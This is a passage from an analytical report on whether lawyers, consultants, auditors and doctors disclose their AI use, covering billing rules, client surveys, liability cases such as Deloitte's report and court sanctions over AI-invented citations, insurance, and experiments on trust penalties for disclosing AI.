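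The decision is of limited use in working out what lawyers can charge, because a solicitor's hourly rate is supposed to cover her office costs and a person without a lawyer has no such rate. But when the loser pays the winner's costs, the opponent also has good reason to question the bill. A loyal client may never query ten hours for a memo, but an opponent who has to pay for them can argue that a competent lawyer with AI would have needed four. An English firm that hides its use of AI in a case that goes to court therefore has to consider the opponent as well as its client.

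### When the client must be told

None of these rules makes lawyers tell every client about every use of AI. Opinion 512 requires it in certain situations:

- The client asks how the lawyer did the work or whether AI was involved.
- The client's contract or written guidelines require disclosure.
- The lawyer wants to put confidential information into a tool that may learn from it. This needs the client's informed consent, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough.
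- The AI's output will influence a significant decision, such as an estimate of whether the client will win.
- AI use affects the basis or reasonableness of the fee.

The duty to answer honestly when asked matches the passive disclosure that Hwang and colleagues found among freelancers. If a lawyer uses a secure tool for routine drafting and the contract doesn't mention AI, the lawyer can often wait for the client to raise the subject without breaking any of these rules.

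The fee condition could cover much more, because under hourly billing any AI that saves time changes what the client pays. Read strictly, it would mean disclosing almost all useful AI. The Alabama State Bar states that no Alabama rule requires disclosure in all circumstances, and asks lawyers to "consider" telling clients when AI may affect the fee. Further on, however, its list of best practices for billing tells lawyers to disclose AI use that affects the fee, though this is not a binding rule.

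Rules against billing for saved time protect clients from paying too much, but they leave lawyers free to hide how the work was done. An honest invoice can show four hours for a memo without showing that it would once have taken ten, or that AI wrote the first draft.

Alabama's advice on records might do more to expose padded bills. The state bar recommends that lawyers record which tool they used, when, for what task, what it produced and how they checked it. Someone who suspected a padded bill could compare this record with the timesheet, although a lawyer who intended to pad her bills would have good reason not to keep one.

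### What clients write into their contracts

Many large companies give their law firms outside-counsel guidelines, which set terms on staffing, expenses and the format of bills. These guidelines can also forbid AI, require consent before each use, or require firms to report AI use afterwards. Opinion 512 obliges lawyers to disclose AI use when the guidelines require it, so a breach can be an ethics violation as well as a breach of contract.

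Clients want different things from these terms. In a survey covered in Bloomberg Law's *Most In-House Litigation Teams Using Advanced AI, Despite Risks*, some companies did not want their outside lawyers to use AI at all, while others wanted them to use it to reduce costs. Among supporters, 37% cited lower costs, 37% cited time savings and 27% cited accuracy. A firm that uses AI may therefore face objections from the first group, while the second may ask for refunds.

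In Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report* (2026), most in-house lawyers who work with law firms expected transparency about AI and wanted the efficiency gains reflected in the bill. A firm that reports that AI drafted a contract therefore tells the client where to ask for a discount, so the ratchet effect applies here too.

Standard billing codes give clients little information about AI use. Many companies require their law firms to label each time entry with a code from the Uniform Task-Based Management System, which lets software sort legal bills. The code A102 means research and A103 means drafting or revising. An entry of 1.2 hours under A103 looks the same whether the lawyer typed every word or corrected a draft from Claude. To tell the difference, the client needs a separate field or a note in the description. To calculate a saving, it also needs an estimate of how long the task would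 have taken by hand. Only the lawyers can supply that estimate, and they have a financial incentive to keep it low.

Corporate clients have more bargaining power than individuals do. According to Above the Law's *Corporate Legal Departments Are Done Subsidizing Biglaw’s Business Model* (2026), corporate legal teams have discussed using their own AI to press firms on fees, either by taking work back in-house or by insisting on alternatives to hourly billing. A family that needs a will has neither option and is unlikely to give its lawyer written guidelines.

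### Do in-house teams see the savings?

Everlaw, which sells AI software for legal work, surveyed 300 in-house legal professionals in the United States with the polling firm Wakefield Research. In 2026, 86% used generative AI for legal work, up from 52% in 2025 and 23% in 2024. Of the teams that use law firms, 54% said they already sent out less work because of AI, and another 44% expected to do so within a year.

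They also reported savings on the work they still sent out. In Pasternak's *New Research* (2026), written for Everlaw, 13% described the savings from their law firms' use of AI as significant, 56% as moderate and 23% as slight, while 8% had seen none. A year earlier, 59% had seen no noticeable savings, according to Law360's *In-House Teams Increasing GenAI Use, Relying Less On Firms*.

If both figures are right, law firms went from keeping most of the gains to sharing them in a single year. But the two surveys are hard to compare. The earlier one, Everlaw's *Generative AI's Growing Strategic Value for Corp Law Depts*, covered 657 people in 30 countries, while the later one covered only Americans. Many respondents in 2025 also did not know whether their firms used AI, so they could hardly have noticed savings from it. Some of the change may therefore come from firms talking more about AI,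 regardless of any change in their bills. "Moderate" is also a respondent's impression, which was not checked against invoices.

There is evidence against the claim that companies are dropping their outside lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *Legal Teams Lean More on Outside Providers and AI, Survey Shows* (2026) covered a survey by the consultancy FTI and Relativity, another legal software company. It found that 47% of chief legal officers relied on outside providers to handle increases in work and risk, up from 32% a year before. This need not contradict Everlaw's finding, because a company could do its routine contracts in-house with AI and hire outsiders for a growing number of other problems, and "outside providers" includes more than law firms. Everlaw's 54% is therefore weak evidence of how much legal work companies buy in total.

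### KPMG and its own auditor

KPMG, one of the world's four largest audit firms, hires Grant Thornton UK to audit its own accounts. In 2025, KPMG argued that AI would make the audit cheaper and told Grant Thornton to pass on the savings, according to people familiar with the talks quoted in The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026). KPMG threatened to find another auditor if the fee did not come down significantly.

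The fee fell 14%, from $416,000 in 2024 to $357,000 in 2025, according to company filings cited in The EXP Group's *AI should mean cheaper audits… Right?* Grant Thornton defended its fees by saying that "high‑quality audits rely heavily on expert human judgment" and that the fees reflected this (Balakrishnan, 2026).

The filings confirm the fee cut, but they cannot show that AI caused it, because a big client that threatens to leave can often get a discount whatever argument it uses. Still, the case suggests that staying silent about AI does little to protect a firm's fees when the client already assumes the firm uses it. KPMG did not need Grant Thornton to admit to using AI on the audit. As an audit firm itself, KPMG had its own idea of what AI could do, and it asked for a lower fee on that basis.

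KPMG's own clients can now repeat its argument, though few clients know as much about auditing as KPMG does. In November 2026, KPMG gave them more support by reporting on a pilot of its first AI-based audit of a UK-listed company. According to The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026), KPMG said the AI had asked better questions than its accountants about parts of the client's finances and looked deeper into some issues, although humans still had to step in.

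KPMG presented the pilot as evidence of better audits. Disclosing AI this way makes sense for a firm that wants to protect its fees, because clients have less reason to ask for a discount when told the work is better than when told it is faster. This suggests that professionals may disclose selectively, telling clients about AI that improves the work but not about AI that only saves time.

### Is AI ending the billable hour?

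Some argue that AI will end hourly billing. Clio's *2025 Legal Trends Report* (2025) raises the question of how a lawyer can charge for several hours when AI can do the same work in minutes. Charging for the result would avoid this problem, and clients seem to expect it. Of Everlaw's respondents, 81% thought most legal work would be priced by outcome within five years, and 17% thought this would happen within one.

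Lawyers have heard this before. Above the Law (2026) called the billable hour's obituary "a genre unto itself", and so far the data on fees are on the side of the sceptics. They come from different markets and count different things:

| Source | Where | What it counts | Hourly | Fixed or flat fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambrogi | Small and midsized firms, mostly US, first half of 2026 | Firms that bill only this way | 47.7% | 10.3% |
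| Ambrogi | The same firms | Invoices | Not given | 15% |
| Thomson Reuters | US legal market | Money paid to law firms | 90% | Not given |
| Legal Futures | UK and Ireland, 2026 | Legal matters | 32% | 53% |

The first two rows come from the bills of more than 60,000 firms that use software from 8am, a billing and payments company. Ambrogi (2026) reported in *Reports of the Billable Hour's Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds* that the share of firms billing only by the hour rose by about one percentage point in a year, while flat fees fell from 16% of invoices to 15%. The type of work explains most of the variation in flat-fee use. Traffic lawyers sent 88% of their invoices as flat fees, while civil litigators sent 7% and family lawyers 3%. Even in immigration law, where flat fees are common and much of the work is routine documents that AI should handle well, their share fell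 from 68% to 64%.

The 90% figure comes from Thomson Reuters' *The 2000 hour problem*. Law firms' technology spending rose by a record 9.7% in 2025. So firms were buying AI quickly while charging much as they always had.

Britain and Ireland look very different, at least in Legal Futures' *Inside the UK & Ireland Legal Insights Report 2026* (2026), an article by Clio. Some of the gap is due to what each source counts. A fixed-fee will and a two-year lawsuit billed by the hour each count as one matter, but the lawsuit brings in far more money, so a market could have mostly fixed-fee matters and still earn mostly hourly fees. Clio attributes the shift to AI, but the percentages alone can't establish that, because fixed prices for routine legal work existed before ChatGPT.

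Billable hours have held up too. Clio, which sells practice-management software and AI to law firms, tracks the share of an eight-hour day that lawyers record as billable. Its *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026) gives an average of 28% for 2016 and 39% for 2025. Clio projects 42% for 2026, or about 3.4 hours a day, roughly a quarter of an hour more than in 2025.

A simple model of AI and honest billing would not predict this increase. If AI made billable tasks 20% faster on average and lawyers billed only the time they spent, each lawyer would have to complete about 35% more work for billable time to rise from 39% of the day to 42%. Perhaps some did, but there are several less dramatic explanations.

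One possibility is that AI saves time that lawyers weren't billing for. In 2025 the average lawyer recorded no billable work for almost five hours of an eight-hour day, and may have spent that time on work such as administration and finding clients. If AI takes over some of that work, billable hours go up and no client loses anything. Software that tracks time automatically may also record short tasks that lawyers used to forget to log.

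Firms may also be leaving less of their time unbilled. In the 8am data, firms with eleven or more employees recorded slightly fewer hours than a year earlier but billed nearly 12% more, because they invoiced 49% of their recorded time, up from 44%. Most firms did not raise their hourly rates. Clients of these firms could therefore pay for more hours while the lawyers worked slightly less, even if every time entry was accurate. The data do not show whether AI contributed to the change.

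The last explanation is padding. A lawyer who works four hours and records ten raises the billable share of her day just as a busy lawyer does. Neither company can tell the two apart, because both see only what lawyers enter. I see no sign in the figures that padding is common, but they would look much the same if it were.

Revenue figures show the same pattern as the hours, but the cause is similarly uncertain. In the Clio report, 64% of legal professionals at firms that use AI said it had helped revenue, up from 36% in 2025. Firms that use Clio's own AI recorded 8.1% more revenue per responsible lawyer, or about $1,800 a month, than comparable firms that don't. But firms that were already growing may be more likely to buy the software. Gains were also less common among the smallest firms. In Clio's *Small Law Firms Lag Larger Peers on Using AI to Grow Revenue*, 71% of solo lawyers and 75%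 of small firms used AI, but fewer than a third had increased their revenue with it.

The in-house teams that report savings and the firms that report more billable hours may be in different parts of the market. Everlaw surveyed corporate legal departments, which can do some work themselves and negotiate hard over the rest. The 8am data come from small and midsized firms, and many of their clients are people with a divorce, a visa application or a traffic ticket. Those clients are the least able to ask for a share of what AI saves, and outcome pricing will probably reach them last if it replaces hourly billing.

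## Liability: court cases, refunds and insurance

A client who learns that AI wrote most of a memo can question the bill. If the memo is wrong, the client can also cite the use of AI in a lawsuit.

### What an admission gives an opponent

To win a negligence claim, a client generally has to prove that the professional owed them a duty of care, that the work fell below the standard expected of a competent practitioner, and that this caused a loss of a certain size. A lawyer's wrong answer is therefore not negligent if a competent lawyer could have given it.

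Suppose a lawyer sends a company a memo saying that a clause in its contract is enforceable. A court later strikes down the clause, and the company loses $200,000. Competent lawyers disagree about such questions, so the company may struggle to prove that the lawyer was careless and not just wrong. Proving this becomes much easier if the company learns that AI wrote the memo and nobody read the decisions cited in it. A lawyer who can prove she read them all risks much less by admitting that AI wrote the first draft.

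AI use can also breach a contract even if the work is good. The law firm Mallesons describes model clauses for Australian government contracts that forbid suppliers to use certain AI systems or allow them anywhere in their supply chains. Under these clauses, a consultant who discloses that a subcontractor used one of those systems is admitting a breach.

Professionals who don't disclose their use of AI avoid these problems until something goes wrong. The client can then complain of deception as well as the error, and a professional who denies using AI may face a separate penalty for the denial.

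### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review an IT system that automates penalties for people on income support. Deloitte proposed using generative AI, and DEWR agreed that it could analyse the system's code with a ChatGPT-based tool hosted on the department's own cloud account.

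Deloitte's staff also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. In a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025), the firm explained that they had done this with ChatGPT and MyAssist, its in-house AI platform, shortly before delivering the report.

The report was dated 4 July 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the researcher Christopher Rudge noticed the errors, and the Australian Financial Review first reported them. On 22 August the newspaper asked about four sources. Two were books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed.

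Deloitte replied to the department that day, in correspondence that DEWR (2025) later released. In its proposed press statement, the firm said that a few titles "did not fully match the corresponding sources". In its letter, it said the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Neither document mentioned AI. Deloitte also supplied corrections in the letter. Six footnotes had cited one of the invented books, and Deloitte changed all six to cite a real chapter that Crawford had co-written. It replaced an invented article about regulating behaviour through social security with a real one about the office of Australia's information commissioner.

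Five days later the journalist found a more serious error: the report quoted a federal judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that had no such paragraphs. Around this time, someone checking the footnotes also marked an entry as accurate even though its web address ended in the department's domain name, repeated and followed by "+2". Text copied from ChatGPT often contains such fragments, but someone checking only whether a source exists can easily miss them.

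In a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September, Deloitte attributed the errors to AI and said DEWR already knew their cause. DEWR deputy secretary Tania Rishniw disputed this in a letter of 8 September, which DEWR (2025) released in a second set of documents. She wrote that Deloitte's staff had apologised immediately but never told DEWR that AI was responsible. She asked the firm to correct its statement and repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, citing the quality of the report and Deloitte's acknowledgement that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI.

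Deloitte delivered a revised report on 26 September. In the covering letter, Deloitte said the methodology now recorded the AI tool DEWR had approved for the code, but did not mention the AI used for the citations. In October officials told a Senate hearing that Deloitte had refunded A$97,587, or about 22% of the contract, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Deloitte's chief executive formally apologised and accepted that the firm had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes, but did not mention AI (Deloitte, 2025).

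Deloitte may lose more than the refund. By December the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved government suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). The government also plans contract clauses that require transparency about AI and keep contractors fully responsible for their work whether or not they use AI, according to the Oberon Review.

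Deloitte would probably have lost little by telling DEWR beforehand that it was using AI for the citations. The department had already agreed to AI for a more important task, so it had no obvious reason to demand a discount because AI had also formatted the footnotes. Deloitte's staff may have considered this use too minor to mention, as some freelancers do when AI helps them with an email. But because DEWR had approved one use of AI, it could easily have assumed that it knew about all of them.

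### How judges punish denial

Courts have more power than clients to make professionals explain how they worked. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) describes *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) as the first high-profile case of AI-invented citations in the US federal courts. The brief in *Mata* cited seven cases that did not exist. According to Vaquill AI (2026), which sells legal data, the court imposed a $5,000 penalty and based its finding of bad faith partly on the lawyers' false and misleading statements.

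Elrod is chief judge of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In *Fletcher*, evasion clearly raised the penalty. A lower court had ordered a lawyer and his firm to pay about $33,000 towards their opponents' legal fees. Heather Hersh, who worked at the same firm, filed a brief in the appeal. The judges found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in the brief, and asked her how she had checked it.

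Hersh replied that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, and did not mention AI. The judges did not believe her and sent more specific questions. She then named several legal databases and admitted using AI, but said she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges looked up the case summaries in the free databases she had named and found none of the quotations. Two of her other sources, Casetext and vLex, were AI products. The judges concluded that AI had written much or all of the brief and fined her $2,500. They said they would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

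By then the court had already overturned the $33,000 order, so Hersh's side had won despite the brief. The clients also won in *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit case in which two immigration lawyers denied that AI had caused their invented citations. The opposing party, the US Attorney General, had not pointed out the fake cases. Both sides had asked the court to decide without a hearing, and the lawyers noticed the errors only when they had to prepare for one. They came fairly close to avoiding exposure, though the judges might have found the errors anyway.

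Besides the six-month suspension, each lawyer had to pay $2,500 and must disclose AI use in all filings for two years, according to the ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*. By contrast, a magistrate judge in San Jose refused to sanction a lawyer over an allegedly AI-generated citation because the lawyer had promptly corrected her brief and taken steps to prevent a repeat. Law360's *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (2026) reports that the same judge did sanction her for cancelling a deposition at the last minute.

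| Case | What the lawyer did about the problem | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, 2023 | Made false and misleading statements | $5,000 |
| *People v. Crabill*, 2023 | Did not alert the court and blamed an intern | Suspension of a year and a day, with 90 days served |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, 2025–26 | Deleted fake cases but kept the claims that relied on them | $110,204 |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, 2026 | Gave evasive answers | $2,500 |
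| *Lnu v. Blanche*, 2026 | Blamed typing errors and denied AI use | $2,500 each, six-month suspension, two years of AI disclosure |
| San Jose employment case, 2026 | Corrected the brief promptly | None for the citation |

The amounts are weak evidence of how much lying adds to a penalty, because the cases differ in other ways, such as how many citations were false. Hersh had also been in trouble for reckless conduct in an earlier case. The judges' own statements that candour could have reduced the penalty are better evidence. Judges have a reason to say this even if it is only partly true, because they want lawyers to admit misconduct, but the San Jose judge did act on it.

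In *Fletcher* and *Lnu*, the judges punished the lawyers for false content and misleading answers about where it came from, not for failing to mention AI in the original brief. A lawyer who said nothing about AI but checked every citation and answered honestly if asked would have avoided both penalties. The decisions therefore discourage lying about AI use much more than they discourage leaving it unmentioned.

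### Counting the cases

The best-known count of court decisions on AI-invented material is a database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started in spring 2025. It held 206 cases that July (MPR News, 2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

The number of new cases is falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, then 117 in roughly the first seven weeks of the fourth. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI. But the Ninth Circuit warned in *Lnu* that newer systems still misdescribe real cases, which is harder to spot than citing an invented case. Some of the decline may therefore come from errors that nobody notices.

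Most entries do not involve a sanctioned lawyer. When Vaquill AI went through the database in October, 885 of the 1,492 US entries concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. The median sum, among entries that gave one, was $3,000. A suspension or the loss of a client would be much worse for most law firms.

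Other lists are smaller. The barrister Matthew Lee's tracker reached 100 confirmed or suspected UK cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales this year with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). Checking citations would not have exposed one of these cases, in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews and asked for a victim's statement that would make a judge weep.

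All these counts include only failures that came to light, so they do not measure how common hidden use is. Charlotin states that his database does not track all use of AI in court filings. The counts also cannot be used to calculate how often AI-assisted filings go wrong, because nobody knows how many such filings there are.

### Making lawyers certify their use of AI

Courts could ask every lawyer about AI use instead of waiting for an error. After *Mata*, the Fifth Circuit proposed a rule requiring anyone filing a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. The court received thirteen comments, many arguing that existing rules already required accurate filings. It dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website.

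Under the proposed rule, a lawyer could have hidden her use of AI only by signing a false statement, whereas the existing rules let her sign an accurate brief that doesn't mention it. However, it is hard for lawyers to certify that they haven't used AI when legal databases and word processors have it built in. Lawyers could also respond by ticking the AI box on every filing, in which case the judge would learn very little from it.

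Other courts have chosen narrower rules. The Ninth Circuit's two-year disclosure requirement applies only to people it has already caught. One US state changed its court rules in 2026 to require filings to include a verification that legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). This protects judges from invented cases, but a lawyer can truthfully verify the citations without revealing that AI wrote the brief.

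### Chat logs as evidence

A professional's conversations with a chatbot may record what the AI did. In US lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, but privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients. In early 2026, a federal court in New York ruled that a client's chatbot queries about a lawsuit were not privileged, according to 600 Camp's *Two “Must Study” AI Opinions* (2026). A client who asks a chatbot whether her case is weak may therefore have to show her opponent the conversation.

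The ruling concerned a client's queries, so it does not settle whether a lawyer's prompts are protected. US law separately protects material that lawyers prepare for litigation. Consultants usually have no such protection for their ordinary work, and an opponent could ask for the prompts behind a disputed report.

Professionals have a reason to leave no record of their AI use, because a prompt such as "make this look like a thorough analysis" would be very damaging in court, and nobody can demand a conversation that the user never saved. But deleting records after a lawsuit becomes likely can bring sanctions, and a professional without records cannot prove that she checked the AI's work. Some judges also require records, as magistrate judge Peter Kang does when lawyers use AI in his court. Careless users therefore have more to gain from turning off their logs than careful users, who have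 some reason to keep them.

### What insurance covers

Professional liability insurance pays when a client sues over a negligent mistake. It normally excludes deliberate dishonesty, and many policies also exclude fines and refunds of fees. In the example of the $200,000 contract clause, a lawyer whose policy makes her pay the first $10,000 would pay only that amount if the error was merely careless. If the insurer could show that she had knowingly deceived the client, for example by lying about her use of AI to hide the error, she might have to pay the full $200,000.

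Insurers can ask on the application form whether a firm uses AI, what for, and who checks the output. Disclosing AI use may raise the premium, but a false answer may allow the insurer to cancel the policy when a claim arises.

Some insurers have also started to exclude claims involving AI. In 2025 the US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that would rule out almost any claim connected with AI. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI. These apply to general liability policies, which cover injuries, property damage and advertising claims, not bad professional advice.

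A broad AI exclusion in a professional insurance policy gives professionals a strong reason to hide their use of AI. An insurer that pays when a lawyer misreads a contract may refuse if she admits that AI misread it and she failed to notice. That refusal also hurts the client if the lawyer can't afford the damages herself.

### When not using AI is the careless choice

So far AI use has counted against the professional, but this could change as AI gets better than people at some tasks. *Do Androids Dream of Billable Hours?* (Leong, 2026), a guide for lawyers, suggests that they may not realistically be able to carry out their duties without AI tools. This is a commentator's view, not a court ruling, but courts have reasoned this way about older technology. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to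 receive weather warnings, even though few other tugboats had them.

The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later put the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is what the precaution costs, L is the loss it could prevent, and P is the probability of that loss. Suppose that checking a contract with AI, and reviewing the result, costs $400 and lowers the chance of a $200,000 mistake from 2% to 1%. The check prevents an average loss of $2,000, so a lawyer who skips it to save $400 is careless.

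In malpractice cases, however, courts usually pay more attention to what competent colleagues actually do. Hidden AI use could therefore delay courts in treating AI checks as part of the standard of care. If most lawyers check contracts with AI but few admit it, an expert witness may honestly testify that working without AI is normal. Once AI checks do become part of the standard, the incentive to hide AI use reverses, because lawyers who didn't use AI have to explain why.

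### Doctors, patients and mock juries

In medicine, some laws require disclosure to the patient. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write messages to patients about their health. They must state in each message that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. But the law exempts messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed, so a patient may get an AI-written message from a doctor without being told. A 2025 Texas law requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients, even though they must also review the AI's output.

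If a harmed patient sues, the AI's advice may become evidence. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested how jurors might treat such advice by having 2,000 US adults each read one of four stories. In each story, an AI recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who followed the advice were less likely to be held liable than those who rejected it. Doctors who rejected a recommendation for unusual care got no similar protection.

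In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, more than 1,300 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a scan. For the brain bleed, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI. That fell to 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, a difference that could be due to chance, but rose to about 73% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms made them more lenient toward the radiologist.

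A doctor who overrules an AI therefore takes a legal risk if there is a record of what it recommended. She could reduce that risk by following the AI against her own judgment, not consulting it, or using a private chatbot that leaves nothing in the patient's file. The experiments used short written stories, without lawyers or jury deliberation, and did not test how jurors react when they learn that a doctor hid the AI's advice.

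## Controlled experiments: how people judge and pay those who admit using AI

The mock-jury studies changed one detail of a written story and compared how people judged the doctor. Other researchers use the same method to measure the disclosure penalty that Walther described, whether in trust, perceived competence or pay. In their studies, nothing has gone wrong with the work.

### How the experiments work

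In a typical experiment, researchers describe a worker, or show a piece of work, to several hundred people. Half of them, chosen at random, also read that the worker used AI. Everyone then answers the same questions, such as how competent the worker seems. Everything else is identical, so a clear difference between the groups must come from the statement about AI. Studies of real clients can't isolate this effect as cleanly, because professionals who admit to using AI may also do better or worse work than those who don't.

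The size of the penalty depends on whether the comparison group reads nothing about AI or reads that the worker did not use it. A lawyer deciding whether to mention AI chooses between admitting it and staying silent, and her client may already suspect that a silent lawyer uses it. Experiments that compare an admission with a convincing denial therefore tend to overstate what she would lose by telling the client.

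### Trust, and the cost of exposure

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments on trust with more than 5,000 participants, and published them in 2025 as *The transparency dilemma*. In every experiment, people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. According to the university's own account, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), trust fell by 16% when students learned that a professor used AI for grading, 18% when investors saw that a firm's advertisements disclosed AI use, and 20% when clients heard it from a graphic designer. These percentages come from questionnaires and don't measure how much income a designer would lose by disclosing.

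Trust still fell when Schilke and Reimann had people soften the disclosure by saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed its output. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), they argue that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work looks less legitimate when its author draws attention to the AI.

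Trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the AI use, for example after running an AI-text detector (software that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage). Schilke and Reimann infer that being upfront may be the better policy, but that depends on the chance of exposure. If disclosure would lower a client's trust in a designer by 20% and exposure would lower it by 30%, staying silent loses her less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two thirds. Disclosure becomes more attractive in a long relationship because the risk builds up over repeated jobs. If each job carries a 10% chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure in ten jobs is about 65%. Judging by these experiments, a self-interested designer has no reason to mention AI on a single job with little risk of exposure.

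The level of detail in a disclosure may also matter. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, gave 40 people news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed version lowered trust ratings and subscriptions, though with so few participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect of the one-line version. Still, if people penalize a vague notice less than an exact account, professionals have a reason to prefer wording like the general clause in an engagement letter, which tells the client very little.

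Both kinds of disclosure made readers in Prajod's experiment check the sources more often, and the detailed kind had the larger effect. This checking is useful to readers even if the author doesn't welcome it. If the Ellis George lawyer had told his colleagues at K&L Gates where his outline came from, they might have looked up the citations before the special master did.

The evidence on trust has gaps. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) notes that the experiments it reviews used American, Dutch and British participants, and that disclosure had both positive and negative effects in advertising. Readers may also judge a text separately from its author. In a study by Rae, summarised in *LLM or Human?* (2026), people trusted a text about equally whether or not its author had used AI, but they considered the AI user less qualified and thought they had put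 in less effort.

### Competence and effort

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, tested how people judge those who use AI in four experiments with 4,439 participants. They set their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

In the first experiment described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025), 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary software dashboard. The AI group expected managers and colleagues to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace. They were also less willing to tell anyone which tool they had used. Workers with such expectations may hide AI use even if their own manager wouldn't mind it.

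The expectation was justified. Another 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, help from a human colleague or no help, and rated those with AI help as the laziest and least competent. Help from a colleague also saves effort, so having had help can't be the only reason for the harsher ratings. In *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, an earlier summary of the project, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) suggest that AI makes it hard to tell how much a good result owes to the worker's own ability and effort, so observers assume there was little of either.

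In the third experiment, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. Their pay depended on how well the candidate performed, so they could lose money by rejecting a better candidate out of prejudice. Participants who did not use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while those who used it often were more likely to choose daily users.

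The last experiment, with 1,006 participants, varied the job. Participants who did not use AI themselves were more likely to see AI users as lazy, and this led them to rate those candidates as a worse fit, especially for manual tasks such as writing notes by hand. When the task was to send personalised emails, this penalty disappeared, and participants considered AI users slightly better suited to it. AI use therefore seems to count against a worker mainly when people don't see how AI would help with the job.

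Reif told Dolan that the participants were giving first impressions of strangers, and that the penalty might be weaker for someone already known for hard work. So a lawyer who has served a company well for ten years may lose less by disclosing AI use than a freelancer bidding for a first job. The freelancer also has more to lose if she hides it and is found out, because the client has no other reason to trust her.

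### Doctors judged by colleagues and patients

The largest penalty in these studies comes from medicine. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 276 clinicians, mostly physicians, at the Johns Hopkins health system in August and September 2024. Each read one of three versions of a story in which a doctor assesses a patient with diabetes and recommends a new drug. They rated the doctor's skill and competence from 1 to 7 and the patient's overall healthcare experience from one to five stars.

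| How the doctor used AI | Clinical skill | Competence | Healthcare experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| To verify a decision | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| As the main tool for the decision | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

The bottom row reflects more than a penalty for disclosure, because a doctor who lets AI lead the decision has worked differently from one who doesn't, and a colleague could reasonably object to that. The middle row is more troubling, because that doctor reached her own decision and then checked it with AI, yet her skill rating still fell by almost a point. The same clinicians rated AI as somewhat useful for making accurate assessments. A doctor who agrees has reason to check her decisions with AI without telling colleagues, particularly if she depends on them for referrals.

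People also rate doctors lower for using AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor's competence at an average of 3.85 in the control version, 3.71 if the doctor used AI for administration, 3.66 for diagnosis and 3.58 for treatment. Their willingness to make an appointment fell further, from 3.61 to between 3.15 and 3.32. The differences between the three uses were small enough to be due to chance. Participants seem to have reacted more to the mention of AI than to what the doctor did with it, so a doctor who uses it only for paperwork gains little by explaining that.

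*Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* reports a similar result from 1,030 people who saw fictitious advertisements for family doctors. Participants rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent, and were less willing to book with them, than doctors who said they never used it. The effects were stronger among younger participants.

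### Paying less

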